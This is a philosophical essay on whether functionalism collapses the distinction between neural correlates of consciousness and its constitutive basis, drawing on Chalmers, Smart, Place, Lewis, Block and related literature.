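# Correlates and constitution of consciousness: does functionalism remove the distinction?

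## What do correlate, constitutive basis and functionalism mean?

Consciousness here means subjective experience, such as the ache of a tooth or the look of a red door. Neuroscientists look for its correlates, the states or properties that accompany it. Philosophers look for its constitutive basis, which is what being conscious consists in. A system with that basis needs nothing else to be conscious. Functionalism, a leading position in the philosophy of mind since the 1960s, is the view that being in a mental state consists in having a certain functional organisation, whatever the system is made of. A functionalist may therefore suspect that neuroscientists and philosophers are looking for the same thing, since a correlate described in the right terms might be the basis. Critics reply that nobody yet knows which terms are right.

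Suppose the caretaker of an office block paints every fire door red, and no other door. In that building, redness is a correlate of being a fire door, so anyone who needs a fire door can find one by its colour. But being a fire door consists in holding back fire, and a red door in another building may not do that. Philosophers call two properties coextensive when they are present and absent together in all the cases considered, as redness and fire resistance are in the caretaker's building. Water and H₂O are more closely related, because being water consists in being H₂O. A chemist who finds H₂O on a distant planet has therefore found water, and doesn't need to check whether the correlation holds there.

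### Chalmers's definition of a neural correlate

Francis Crick and Christof Koch, who helped start the modern search for neural correlates of consciousness in 1990, chose the word "correlate" because it was neutral about how consciousness and the brain are related, as Michel and Lau note in *On the dangers of conflating strong and weak versions of a theory* (2020). Most researchers now cite the definition that the philosopher David Chalmers gave in *What is a Neural Correlate of Consciousness?* (2000). He defined a neural correlate as a minimal neural system whose states map onto states of consciousness, where a given state of the system is sufficient, under certain conditions, for the corresponding conscious state.

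The conscious states in question may be general, such as being conscious at all or being awake rather than dreaming, or as specific as seeing a horizontal line. Chalmers's main example of the specific kind is a series of experiments by Nikos Logothetis and colleagues, who trained monkeys to press bars to show which image they saw and then presented a different image to each eye. Humans in this situation see the two images alternately even though nothing on the screens changes, an effect called binocular rivalry. Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical stage of vision, kept responding to the image that the monkey was apparently not seeing. In the inferior temporal cortex, further along the visual pathway, the activity of almost all the relevant cells matched the monkey's report. The inferior temporal cortex is therefore a candidate for the correlate of what the monkey sees,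 though Chalmers considers the evidence only suggestive.

Chalmers requires a neural correlate to be sufficient for the experience but not necessary, because two different brain systems might each be enough for pain, and both would then count as correlates. Sufficiency alone is too weak a condition, because a person's total brain state suffices for any experience they have, and identifying that state would not be a discovery. He therefore also requires the correlate to be minimal, meaning that no proper part of it suffices by itself.

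The hardest part of defining a correlate is choosing the range of cases in which the correlation must hold. Chalmers requires it to hold in normally functioning brains, including those given unusual inputs or limited brain stimulation. Ordinary cases alone would not be enough, because in everyday vision even activity in the retina roughly matches what a person sees. Requiring the correlation to hold in all possible cases would be too strict, since hardly anyone believes that an inferior temporal cortex, cut out and kept active in a jar, would go on seeing. Chalmers excludes lesions because damage can alter the brain's architecture and so move the correlate somewhere else.

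Chalmers deliberately keeps the definition minimal, which lets researchers with opposed theories join in one search. He points out that finding a correlate would not by itself explain consciousness, and that the correlate need not even be the system most responsible for producing it. Fink (2016), in *A Deeper Look at the "Neural Correlate of Consciousness"*, describes the definition as widely accepted but argues that it may be unsatisfactory. *Physically Sufficient Neural Mechanisms of Consciousness* objects that "sufficient" has several senses with different consequences. Chalmers specifies that he means sufficient given the laws of nature. He thinks it is arguably coherent to imagine any physical process occurring without consciousness, but he takes it as almost certain that the laws of nature rule this out for a brain like his own.

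Chalmers does not say what makes the correlation hold, and his conditions limit it to brains with normal architecture. He expects correlates to give imperfect but suggestive evidence about infants, animals and some coma patients. A correlate in this sense implies nothing about a system built very differently.

### Two questions under one name

People who contrast correlates with constitution may have either of two questions in mind, and an answer to one can leave the other untouched.

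One question is which brain activity belongs to the basis and which only precedes or follows it. Tuning up comes before nearly every concert and applause comes after it, but the concert consists in neither. Miller (2014), in *Closing in on the constitution of consciousness*, traces his own worry about this to the study of binocular rivalry. His 2001 paper, *Binocular rivalry and the cerebral hemispheres*, proposed that the alternations of rivalry reflect switching between the two halves of the brain. He noticed that this switching might be a matter of attention. The hemispheres could take turns selecting what enters visual consciousness, while visual consciousness itself involved both. Activity that alternated exactly in step with the experience would then be a correlate of it but belong to the selection process rather than the basis.

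In *On the correlation/constitution distinction problem (and other hard problems)* (2007), Miller developed the worry further by imagining the best case for neuroscience, a complete real-time record of every correlate of a conscious state. He thought this record would not be enough to identify the state's constitutive basis, because "not every neural correlate of a conscious state is necessarily constitutive of that state". Some correlates are causes or prerequisites of the basis, and others are its effects. Miller denied that Chalmers's word "minimal" solves this problem, and used a tower of wooden blocks to show how a minimal sufficient set of activities might differ from the constitutive set.

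Even a perfect answer to Miller's question would leave the other one open. In *Correlation, causation, constitution*, Kozuch and Kriegel suppose that neuroscience is finished and has fully identified the correlate. Experience might then be identical with the neural property, constituted by it, or caused by it. These three hypotheses may well make all the same predictions about who experiences what and when. If so, experiments could not settle which is right, and philosophers would have to weigh virtues such as parsimony and modesty. Identity is the most parsimonious because it involves one property instead of two, and causation is the most modest because it is the weakest claim.

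Suppose researchers established that certain activity in the temporal lobe, and nothing before or after it, constitutes a person's experience of seeing a face. That activity takes place in living cells, involves particular chemicals, carries information about faces, and affects what the person goes on to say and remember. In healthy humans these properties may always occur together, as redness and fire resistance do in the caretaker's building. Even an accurate list of brain activities would not show which of these properties the experience consists in, and therefore what else would have the experience. Conversely, someone could be sure that seeing a face consists in a certain pattern of causes and effects without knowing which cells produce it.

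### Identity, realisation and supervenience

Identity is the relation each thing has to itself. A statement of identity can be informative when it uses two names for the same thing. For example, Mark Twain was always in the same room as Samuel Clemens because they were the same man. Likewise, if an experience is identical with a neural property, their correlation needs no further explanation.

Realisation is the relation between a role and whatever fills it. Kidneys filter the blood in most people and a dialysis machine does it for some, so kidneys and dialysis machines are both realisers of that role.

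Supervenience is a form of dependence in which A supervenes on B when there can be no difference in A without a difference in B. For example, the winner of a football match supervenes on the goals. If two matches have the same goals, the home side wins both or neither, but matches that end 1–0 and 3–2 can have the same winner despite their different goals. Philosophers who think that different brain states can give rise to the same experience often give up the claim that experiences are identical to brain states and keep only the weaker claim that they supervene on them.

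How strong the dependence is depends on what "can" means. Kozuch and Kriegel call supervenience metaphysical when experience could not differ without a difference in the brain in any possible circumstances, however remote, and nomological when only the laws of nature rule this out. A dualist, who thinks experience is something over and above the physical, can accept nomological supervenience and say, much as Chalmers does, that basic laws connect experiences to brain states. On that view the brain state would not be a constitutive basis, because consciousness would also require those laws.

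Kozuch and Kriegel use "constitution" for a relation closer than causation and looser than identity, like that of a lump of clay to the statue it makes up. They admit that it is more mysterious than causation or identity. Either identity or constitution would give consciousness a constitutive basis, but causation alone would not.

### Functionalism

Block (1996), in *What is functionalism?*, introduces functionalism with the example of a carburettor. Anything that mixes fuel and air in an internal combustion engine is a carburettor, whatever it is made of. Similarly, in Block's formulation of functionalism, a state's causal relations to other mental states, sensory inputs and behavioural outputs make it the mental state it is. The pattern of these relations is the state's functional role.

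Pain is the standard example. Block starts from a theory of pain that he cheerfully calls moronic: sitting on a tack causes pain, and pain causes anxiety and saying "ouch". To turn the theory into a definition, a functionalist replaces each mental word with a variable and claims that something fits the pattern:

$$\text{being in pain} = \text{being an } x \text{ such that } \exists P\,\exists Q\,[\text{sitting on a tack causes } P,\ P \text{ causes } Q \text{ and “ouch”, and } x \text{ is in } P]$$

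The symbol $\exists P$ means "there is a property $P$". The definition is not circular, because neither "pain" nor "anxiety" occurs on the right-hand side. The same method works for a serious psychological theory with hundreds of mental terms, but it does not specify how finely the theory has to describe the pattern (its grain).

Nothing on the right-hand side refers to nerves either, so $P$ might be a state of the brain in a human and a state of the circuits in a robot. Block explains the point, as David Lewis understood it, with a lottery. The winning number may be 17 one week and 596 the next, and it would be silly to look for a numerical property they share that makes them winners. But it is less certain that any mental state actually has several realisers. The philosopher Hilary Putnam claimed in 1967 that humans and octopuses have different realisers for pain, but Kozuch and Kriegel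 report that many philosophers now think each mental property probably has a single realiser in the actual world, though it could have had others.

To realise a functional role, a system must do more than pass through the right sequence of states once. Block considers a simple machine that announces, after each signal, whether it has received an odd or an even number of signals. Someone could shout "one" twice at a bucket of water and afterwards pair the bucket's successive physical states with the machine's two states. The pairing fits everything that happened, but the bucket does not realise the machine, because a realiser would also have responded correctly to inputs it never received. Since a functional role includes what a system would do, a record of what it did may not be enough to show that it occupies the role.

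Functionalism is a theory of what all pains have in common, not of what creatures are made of. A state of an immaterial soul could play the role of pain if the soul behaved regularly enough. Most functionalists have still been physicalists in the modest sense that they take each particular pain to be a physical state. They reject only the stronger physicalist claim that some physical feature makes them all pains.

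Pain also shows where people resist functionalism. Distracting us and making us say "ouch" may well be part of pain's causal role, but a functionalist about consciousness has to say that the way pain feels is also a matter of organisation. Block doubts this. He imagines an army of people who together carry out all the functions of a human mind and are connected to a robot body, and asks whether the army as a whole would feel anything.

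### One theory read in two ways

The same theory can be read as a claim about what accompanies consciousness or as a claim about what constitutes it. Michel and Lau argue this using integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi and others developed and which links consciousness to a particular measure of complexity in a system's causal structure. Michel and Lau, who are critics of the theory, distinguish three notions that they think its supporters confuse. A marker is any evidence that helps to tell whether someone is conscious. A neural correlate is defined as in Chalmers. A constituent is identical with consciousness, as H₂O is with water, and so is necessary as well as sufficient for it.

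The difference between a marker and a correlate matters in practice. Global workspace theory holds that a content becomes conscious when the brain broadcasts it widely to many specialised systems. Supporters of the theory once took an electrical brain signal called the P3b to be a neural correlate of consciousness. Later experiments found it neither necessary nor sufficient for consciousness, but clinicians can still use it as a marker in patients who do not respond.

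Integrated information theory can be read as a proposal about markers or as a statement of what constitutes consciousness. On the first reading, the theory is that measures of integrated information distinguish people who are awake or dreaming from people in a coma, under anaesthesia or in dreamless sleep, and researchers choose a measure by testing the candidates. Michel and Lau consider this scientifically plausible and cite a good deal of supporting evidence. On the second reading, the theory is that an experience is identical with a pattern of integrated information, and its supporters derive the right measure from supposedly self-evident axioms.

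The evidence for the first reading gives little support to the second. A network that broadcasts information widely may need to be complex, so a global workspace theorist would expect much the same data. Waking people also think and remember more than unconscious people do, and the measures may be tracking that difference. Computing integrated information exactly takes time that grows faster than exponentially with the number of components, so researchers use approximations, which do not always agree.

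The two readings have very different implications outside the cases studied. Using integrated information as a marker in hospital patients implies nothing about logic gates. Supporters of the identity, however, have accepted that a set of inactive logic gates would be conscious, and Tononi and Koch have written that a digital computer running a faithful simulation of a human brain "would experience next to nothing". So the theory in its stronger form is not functionalist, even though it allows the same causal structure to occur in different materials. It implies that two systems could perform all the same functions and only one be conscious, because their physical causal structures differ.

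Michel and Lau doubt that any neural state will turn out to be a constituent. Biological systems often do the same job with different parts, which biologists call degeneracy. If the same experience can occur after one connection changes in a network of tens of thousands of nodes, the original arrangement was not necessary for it. This is a good argument against identifying an experience with one exact neural arrangement, but a much weaker one against identifying it with something that all the slightly different arrangements share, which could be a functional role.

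## Why might a functionalist say the right correlate simply is the basis?

If an experience consists in a functional role, neuroscientists who described a correlate by its role, and described it correctly, would seem to have found the basis already. Few authors state this reasoning as a whole, but most of its parts are in print. Put together, they make an argument with four steps:

1. Being conscious is having some functional property, F.
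2. Researchers find a property, G, that goes along with consciousness, and they describe it functionally.
3. If their description is right, G is F.
4. A thing is not a correlate of itself.

It follows that, if the description is right, G is consciousness, and no question remains about what connects the two.

Steps 1 and 2 come from Thomas Clark, a functionalist. In *Function and Phenomenology* (1995) he argues that experience is identical to certain functions that carry information and control behaviour, and he leaves neuroscientists to discover which functions by looking for correlations. Step 3 resembles Polák and Marvan's claim in *Neural Correlates of Consciousness Meet the Theory of Identity* (2018) that a conscious state is identical with the right neural correlate, whatever that turns out to be. They are not functionalists, so a functionalist has to replace the neural property in their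 claim with a functional one. Step 4 comes from J.J.C. Smart's *Sensations and brain processes* (1959).

The argument is valid. If C stands for being conscious and R for the claim that the description is right, the reasoning is:

$$C = F, \qquad R \rightarrow (G = F), \qquad \text{therefore}\quad R \rightarrow (G = C)$$

The conclusion follows from the premises, because if C is the same property as F, and F is the same property as G, then C is G. But the conclusion still includes R. A functionalist who wants to say outright that researchers have found the basis must also establish R, and none of the four steps shows how.

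The argument hardly needs step 4. Someone who uses "correlate" for anything that goes along with consciousness could say that consciousness correlates with itself, though that would be an odd thing to say. On any use of the word, if G and consciousness are one property, there is no question about how they are related.

### Smart and Place on discovering that two things are one

Smart argued that sensations are brain processes, and that "You cannot correlate something with itself." Detectives can correlate footprints with a burglar, but if Bill Sikes is the burglar, they can't correlate him with the burglar. In Smart's view, anyone who spoke of a correlation between sensations and brain processes was treating them as two things. Sensations would then lie outside the physical world, and laws would have to link each one to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons. Smart could not believe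 in such laws because he expected any new basic law of nature to concern simple constituents.

Smart meant identity in the strict sense in which 7 is the smallest prime number greater than 5. Lightning is an electrical discharge in this sense and does not merely accompany one. He thought the look of lightning might well be a correlate of the discharge, because on his view the look is a brain state that lightning causes. The same discharge can therefore have correlates and also be identical with lightning, which people could talk about long before they knew about electricity.

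U.T. Place, in *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), had already explained how an identity can be a discovery by separating two uses of the word "is". In "a square is an equilateral rectangle" the word gives a definition, while in "his table is an old packing case" it tells us what something is composed of, which has to be checked by looking. The words "table" and "packing case" have unconnected meanings but here refer to one object. Place proposed that consciousness is a process in the brain in this second sense of "is", as a scientific hypothesis that could turn out to be false.

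Place saw that a correlation would not be enough to confirm that consciousness is a brain process. The tides vary systematically with the phases of the moon, but nobody thinks a record of tide levels is a record of the moon's phases. We do identify lightning with moving electric charges, because physics explains why an observer sees a flash when charges move through the air. Place concluded that two sets of observations concern the same event when the scientific ones, together with the relevant theory, immediately explain the everyday ones. For consciousness, the everyday observations are people's reports of their own experience, so physiologists would have to explain those reports by what was happening in the brain.

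Place thought they could. He believed the task looked harder than it was because of a mistake he called the phenomenological fallacy, which is to suppose that people describing their experience are describing objects on a kind of inner screen. Someone who reports a green after-image has no green object inside them for physiologists to find. The person means that they are having the sort of experience they normally have when they look at a green patch of light.

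Explaining reports is a much better test than correlation, but it does not get a functionalist as far as step 3. The packing case makes up one man's table, but being a table does not consist in being a packing case, since a carpenter can make a table from planks. Place noticed that his own thesis was more general than the claim about one table, because it covered all conscious states. He imagined a world in which every table was a packing case, and thought that people there would regard tables as a kind of packing case, as we regard red as a kind of colour. This should worry a functionalist, because those people would have a perfect correlation and a true account of what each table was made of, but by a functionalist's standards they would still be wrong about what being a table consists in.

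### Does identity explain a correlation?

Smart admitted that no conceivable experiment could decide between his view and epiphenomenalism, which holds that brain processes cause experiences but experiences cause nothing. He compared the choice to one nineteenth-century geologists faced when the naturalist Philip Gosse claimed that God had created the earth around 4000 BC with the fossils already in the rocks. No evidence could refute Gosse, but his theory left millions of facts about fossils unexplained. Smart thought that simplicity counted just as heavily against dualism. By contrast, he considered it a purely empirical question whether consciousness is a process in the brain, the heart or the liver.

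Several philosophers have since turned the appeal to simplicity into what Eronen (2014), in *Hypothetical Identities*, calls the explanatory argument. He attributes it to Ned Block and Robert Stalnaker (1999) and Brian McLaughlin (2010), among others, and criticises it. The argument starts from a perfect correlation: for every type of conscious state there is a type of physical state such that a being is in one if and only if it is in the other, in merely possible cases as well as actual ones. If the two types are identical, we would expect this correlation, whereas a dualist has to accept it as a basic fact. The argument concludes that identity is the best explanation and that we are therefore justified in believing it. A functionalist could replace "physical" with "functional" throughout and use the result to support step 1.

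Jaegwon Kim (2005) objected that identities do not explain correlations, or anything else. He said scientists explain a correlation by finding a single process that underlies both phenomena or a common cause of both, and do not generally do it by declaring the two identical. He also argued that a correlation implies two distinct things, so Smart's remark counts against Smart's own side. McLaughlin replied that his premise uses the word "correlation" only in its title, and that science does include explanations by identity. James Clerk Maxwell, for example, calculated that electromagnetic waves travel at the speed of light and conjectured that light waves are electromagnetic waves. McLaughlin held that this identity explains why the two are always present together.

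Eronen answers that Maxwell identified light with electromagnetic waves to explain why they had the same speed, and that their always occurring together played no part in his reasoning. Eronen finds the same pattern in research on the eye. In 1969 Barlow and Levick reported very rare cells in the cat's retina that responded sluggishly to light and responded more as the light grew brighter. Other researchers have since discovered rare retinal cells in mammals that contain the pigment melanopsin and respond in the same way. These are probably the same cells, and researchers can test this by checking whether whatever is true of one group is true of the other. Defenders of the explanatory argument accept that no such test could separate their view from dualism.

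Eronen adds that two properties can occur together by law without being the same property. In his example, an organism has a heart if and only if it has a circulatory system, but these are different properties. Brandon Towl uses research on thirst and the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, to argue that relations other than identity can explain the correlations neuroscientists find.

The French paper *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* presents a dilemma for the explanatory argument. Either mind–brain correlations do not call for an explanation, in which case the argument has nothing to start from, or mind–brain identities are brute facts on a par with the dualist's laws. This is probably less damaging than it sounds. A defender of identity can start with evidence that does not assume whether the experience and the brain process are one thing or two,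 such as people's reports and brain scans taken at the same time. An account of how the brain process leads to the reports would explain why the reports and scans match. The causal account would then provide most of the explanation, as Place wanted, and the identity would add only the claim that there is nothing else to explain.

Functionalists have a reply to Eronen that Smart's followers may lack. Eronen agrees that scientists have identified heat with mean kinetic energy, on the grounds that the two play the same causal role. He thinks consciousness is different because experiences can't be analyzed in terms of causes and effects. But functionalists about consciousness think experiences can be analyzed this way. If they are right, consciousness could be identical with a functional property for the same kind of reason that heat is mean kinetic energy.

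Philosophers disagree about whether an analysis of this kind is necessary. Chalmers and Jackson (2001), in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation*, hold that explaining a phenomenon reductively, in terms of more basic facts, requires first analysing the concept of it. Block and Stalnaker deny this. A functionalist who agrees with them can treat step 1 as a hypothesis and defend it on grounds of simplicity, without claiming that it follows from what "conscious" means.

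### The same argument with neurons in place of functions

Simplicity gives a functionalist limited help, because people who reject functionalism can appeal to it equally well, as Polák and Marvan do. They begin by arguing that an experience cannot be an effect of its neural correlate. Causes are distinct from their effects, so if a brain process caused a pain, the pain would have to be either another physical process or something non-physical. Their example is the activity of C-fibres, nerve fibres that philosophers often mention in discussions of pain. These fibres run to the spinal cord and help to cause some pains, but according to Polák and Marvan, the pain itself is activity in a brain system that probably includes parts of the prefrontal and insular cortex.

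They say that conscious states are identical with whichever neural processes are the right correlates, and that the language of correlation will eventually become obsolete. This is the conclusion of the four-step argument, applied to neural properties. They do not choose between rival theories about which processes are the right correlates, but they think the identities hold at every level of generality, with one type of neural process for pain as a whole and others for particular kinds of pain, down to experiences a person can barely tell apart.

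Polák and Marvan expect some variation between brains within each neural type, but they doubt that the same experience could occur in a radically different material. They cite an experiment in which researchers rerouted nerve fibres from ferrets' eyes so that visual information reached the auditory cortex. The ferrets learned to use it, but their ability to tell things apart was significantly worse than normal. Polák and Marvan take this to suggest that a large change in the neural process brings a change in the mental state. They add that artificial systems, which have no brains, may have no experiences at all. The experiment is weak evidence for that, because rerouting the fibres may well have altered the functional organisation too, in which case a functionalist would expect the same result.

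An identity theorist's reasoning is as valid as the functionalist's. Suppose that being conscious is having a neural property N. If researchers find a neural property that goes along with consciousness and describe it correctly, it is N. The same experiments could be used in both arguments, because the neural process and its functional role occur together in a healthy human. Each view counts one property where a dualist counts two, so neither is simpler in that respect. The two views differ on whether a robot with the right functional organisation and no neurons would be conscious. A functionalist therefore needs some reason for step 1 other than a perfect correlation in humans.

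### Clark on finding the functions

Clark thinks investigators should start with the simpler hypothesis that experience is identical to certain functions of the brain, and should not assume an extra ingredient before any evidence requires it. He objects that Chalmers, by asking why experience "arises from" or "accompanies" these functions, already assumes that it is something other than the functions. Clark does not claim that the identity hypothesis is obviously true, and he allows that experience may turn out not to correlate with any particular set of functions.

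If true, the hypothesis would explain why the similarities and differences we see between colours roughly match the organisation of the neural system that processes colour. Clark explains the match by saying that the experience and the processing are one thing under two descriptions. But Polák and Marvan could give the same explanation, so the match is better evidence against dualism than for functionalism in particular.

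Clark regards it as "an empirical matter that only neuroscience can answer" which processes constitute consciousness. He proposes that they are the central processes that represent the world and the body and normally dominate the control of behaviour. He finds a clue in blindsight, a condition in which people can respond to objects in a part of their visual field where they report seeing nothing. Their responses are very limited, and Clark suggests that the difference between these and normal vision may show which functions conscious vision consists in. This seems a sensible place to look, but the comparison will leave several functions as candidates, because someone with blindsight who cannot describe an object also tends not to act on it without prompting.

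Clark leaves open whether the answer will be functional in the usual sense. He suspects that consciousness is a set of informational processes that many different physical systems could realise, but he also mentions the possibility that it depends on a physical process, such as a neural oscillation at 40 hertz. In his view, neither outcome would require science to recognise a new kind of basic entity. Even if he is right, the two outcomes have very different consequences for other systems. Clark believes that any system, artificial or natural, is conscious if it carries out the right functions. But if consciousness were a particular oscillation in neurons, an electronic system could carry out the same informational processes and lack it.

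So Clark accepts step 1 but still has to find out which functions constitute experience, though he no longer asks what else must be added to them to produce it. He doesn't assume it will be obvious whether the functions that researchers find to be correlated with consciousness are the right ones.

### Temperature and mean kinetic energy

The four steps work well for the temperature of a gas. People knew what temperature did before they knew anything about molecules. Heat flows from a hotter thing to a colder one until they reach the same temperature, and a gas at constant pressure expands as it warms. Suppose that having a certain temperature is having whatever property plays this role. Physicists found that the mean kinetic energy of the molecules correlates with temperature and showed that it plays the role. Nobody now wonders why a gas with more kinetic energy per molecule is always hotter.

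Physicists needed more than the correlation to show this. Molecules exert pressure on the walls of a container by bouncing off them. If $N$ molecules with mean kinetic energy $\bar{E}$ occupy a volume $V$, mechanics gives the pressure $P$ through the equation on the left below. Measurements on thin gases give the equation in the middle, where $T$ is the temperature and $k$ is a constant:

$$PV = \tfrac{2}{3}N\bar{E}, \qquad PV = NkT, \qquad \text{so}\quad \bar{E} = \tfrac{3}{2}kT$$

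The motion of the gas molecules explains a gas thermometer's reading, and Place wanted the same kind of explanation for reports of experience.

If physicists had only ever studied helium, they could mistake a perfect correlate of temperature for temperature itself. Helium atoms all have practically the same mass, so their mean kinetic energy and mean square speed are proportional, and both rise and fall with temperature in every sample. If the physicists concluded that temperature is mean square speed, they would be wrong despite the perfect correlation, because argon atoms are about ten times as heavy and have only about a tenth of the mean square speed at the same temperature.

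Even "mean kinetic energy" is too loose a description of temperature. Nitrogen molecules spin as well as move from place to place, so at room temperature their total kinetic energy is on average about two-thirds greater than that of helium atoms. Only the average energy of movement from place to place is the same in both gases. A physicist who worked only with helium would have no reason to make this distinction, because helium atoms have no comparable spinning motion.

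Physicists with several gases can correct these mistakes because they can tell independently when two gases are at the same temperature, by putting them in contact and seeing whether heat flows. Consciousness researchers are mostly in the position of the physicists with only helium. To find out which of two functional properties matters, they would need a system that had one without the other, and they would need to know whether it was conscious. In humans they can rely heavily on people's reports. But whether a report from a very different system is good evidence of experience may depend on which functional property matters, which is what they were trying to find out.

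The example also shows that step 3 depends on what "right" means. A description might be right in the weak sense that it is true of whatever accompanies consciousness in the cases studied. Researchers can hope to give such a description, but step 3 may then be false, because the helium physicists' description was also right in this sense and the property they described was not temperature. Or a description might be right in the stronger sense that it picks out the property that being conscious consists in. Step 3 is then trivially true, but researchers could not know that their description was right unless they already knew what consciousness consists in. The argument seems to remove the question of constitution only if we establish that the description is right in the weaker sense and then draw a conclusion that requires the stronger one.

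A functionalist who accepts step 1, that being conscious is having F, has already chosen identity over the two alternatives that Kozuch and Kriegel compare with it. They chose it because they accept a philosophical theory, not because they found a correlation. They still have to find out which property F is. Functionalists disagree about whether F is a role or the state that fills it, and about how much detail a description of F should include.

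## Which versions of functionalism does that argument need?

The four-step argument begins with the claim that being conscious is having some functional property F. Role functionalists accept this, but not all functionalists do. Realiser functionalists say that a mental state is whatever fills the role, and Chalmers holds that the right organisation brings experience with it by a law of nature but is not the same thing as experience. Functionalists also disagree about whether anyone who understands words like "pain" can say what the role is, or only scientific psychologists can. How much the argument proves depends on which of these views its user holds.

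### The role and the state that fills it

Suppose, for simplicity, that in humans the firing of C-fibres has the causes and effects of pain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on functionalism, this leaves open whether pain is the firing itself or the more abstract property of being in some state or other that plays that causal role. Role functionalists identify pain with the abstract property, while realiser functionalists identify it with the firing and treat the role as a description we use to find the right state.

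"The goalkeeper" picks out a different person in each football team, but being the goalkeeper is the same thing in all of them. Realiser functionalists think "pain" works like "the goalkeeper", and role functionalists think it works like "being the goalkeeper".

The four-step argument suits role functionalism best. If being conscious is having a state with a certain role, and researchers correctly describe G as having a state with that role, then G is the constitutive basis. The researchers still can't conclude that the neural correlate is the basis, because that correlate is only what realises the role in humans. So a neuroscientist who finds the activity that accompanies seeing a face also has to say what that activity does.

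Role functionalism has a well-known difficulty explaining how pain causes behaviour. If I stub my toe and wince, we assume that the pain made me wince. But if the firing of C-fibres is enough to explain the wince, the abstract property that role functionalism identifies with pain seems to play no part in causing it. Block illustrates the problem with a bullfighter's cape, which is provocative if it has some property, say redness, that makes bulls angry. The redness provokes the bull, and it would be strange to add that the provocativeness provokes it too. Some role functionalists reply that a cause is just something the effect depends on in the right way, so pain can cause a wince because I wouldn't have winced without it.

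This difficulty affects the search for the basis of consciousness. Place thought we should identify experience with a brain process when that process explains what people report. If only the realiser causes the reports, his test identifies experience with the realiser. A role functionalist who wants to use reports as evidence about which role matters therefore needs the reply about dependence, or something like it.

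### Lewis's madman and Martian

In his 1980 essay *Mad Pain and Martian Pain*, David Lewis imagined two people who are in pain. The madman's pain feels like ours but has the wrong causes and effects. It is brought on by moderate exercise on an empty stomach. It helps him concentrate on mathematics and makes him cross his legs and snap his fingers, and he doesn't want to get rid of it. The Martian's pain has the usual causes and effects, but he has no neurons. When you pinch him, small cavities in his feet inflate. Alward explains in *Mad, Martian, but not Mad Martian Pain* (2004) that plain functionalism cannot count the madman as being in pain, because his state does not play the pain role, and that the identity theory cannot count the Martian as being in pain, because he lacks C-fibres.

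Lewis's solution was to define pain relative to a population, as the state that typically plays the pain role there. The Martian is in pain because inflated cavities play that role in Martians. The madman is in pain because he is in the state that plays it in most humans, though not in him. Eric Schwitzgebel, in *David Lewis, Anesthesia by Genocide* (2011), describes this as an attempt to steer between a "flat-footed" functionalism and an equally flat-footed identity theory.

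Lewis (1994), in *Reduction of Mind*, sets out the reasoning for any mental state M and physical state P:

$$M = \text{the occupant of the } M\text{-role}, \qquad P = \text{the occupant of the } M\text{-role}, \qquad \text{therefore}\quad M = P$$

The first premise comes from the meaning of the mental word and the second from science. The identity follows from these premises, so Lewis doesn't need Smart's appeal to simplicity. If different states fill the role in different kinds of creature, the conclusion holds for one kind at a time. Pain in humans may be a pattern of neural activity, and pain in Martians something else. Lewis also thinks the identity is contingent, because some other state might have filled the role.

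On this view the neural correlate of pain, once neuroscientists have separated it from its causes and effects, is human pain. The functional description only picks it out. So step 1 of the argument is false if it is about the state that Lewis calls pain. But he also recognises a property that everyone in pain shares, whatever their kind, namely being in the state that fills the role for their own kind. He won't call this property pain because he thinks it is too much of a mixture to cause anything. Saying that it did would be like saying that meat frying in Footscray cooked because it was either frying in Footscray or boiling in Bundoora. Lewis wrote that he had no idea whether he was a functionalist. Block classes him as a functionalist about having pain, and says the dispute over whether he is a physicalist is partly about words.

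A functionalist could therefore defend the argument by applying it to the shared property, but that property depends on facts about other people. Schwitzgebel's title refers to an awkward result. If someone killed enough ordinary humans, the madman's state might no longer be the one that typically plays the pain role in his population, and his pain would then stop without any change in his brain.

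It can also be hard to say which population is the relevant one. Lewis suggested four considerations: it should be ours, because "pain" is our word; the creature should belong to it; the creature should not be exceptional in it; and it should be a natural kind, such as a species. The last three favour counting the Martian with other Martians, and they outweigh the first. The madman is exceptional among humans, but the other three considerations favour counting him with us. The considerations give no obvious answer for a robot that is the only one of its type. On Lewis's view, we might not be able to tell whether a system is in pain just by examining its own organisation.

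Realisers may vary less than they seem to. Lewis imagines two calculators of the same design that store a carried digit in different registers because a switch is set differently in each. He would say that the same state fills the role in both: the state of whichever register the switch selects. But this description of the realiser is fairly abstract, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a realiser may count as a functional state relative to a lower level of description. So the choice between role and realiser is not sharp until we specify how much detail the role includes.

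### Common sense or psychology

A functionalist of either kind also has to say where the description of the role comes from. Analytic functionalists think it comes from the meanings of mental words. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, Lewis treats common-sense psychology as a theory and uses it to define mental states. In his later work he adds that our knowledge of this theory is mostly tacit, like our knowledge of grammar, so we recognise the platitudes about pain when we hear them even though we can't list them.

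Analytic functionalism leaves less to discover because anyone who understands a mental word already knows, at least tacitly, what the state consists in. A demographer can find out how long widows live, but she doesn't discover that being a widow consists in having lost a spouse. Similarly, neuroscientists could discover which brain state fills the role of pain, but not what the role is. If this is true of consciousness, an experiment can't reveal a functional basis we didn't already know. Global workspace theory, for example, could describe how humans realise consciousness but not what consciousness is, since nobody learns about broadcasting in the brain by learning the word "conscious". The conclusion of the four-step argument may still be true, but the correlation in step 2 doesn't support it.

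Common sense probably doesn't have enough detail for this. Block worries that if we describe inputs and outputs very abstractly, a wealthy eccentric could manipulate the economy of Bolivia so that it had the right organisation. He also mentions lobotomy patients, who often say their pains feel the same as before but no longer bother them. If bothering us is part of what "pain" means, these patients are contradicting themselves, yet we seem to understand them. Lewis might answer that, like the madman, they are in the state that bothers most people but does not bother them.

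Colour experiences are harder to define functionally. An analytic functionalist might define the experience of reddish orange partly by the viewer's judgement that it is more like red than like yellow. Two people with systematically swapped colour experiences could still agree on every such judgement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives analytic functionalists two options: deny that the swap makes sense, or look for a richer source of information than common sense.

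Psychofunctionalists define mental states using scientific psychology, which is a richer source than common sense. The philosopher Jerry Fodor's example was the decay of memory traces, a process psychologists might propose to explain forgetting. Something counts as trace decay because of its role in the system, but English speakers don't know that role just by knowing the language. A scientific theory might also separate depression from sadness where common sense can't, and drop categories that lack evidence, such as hysteria.

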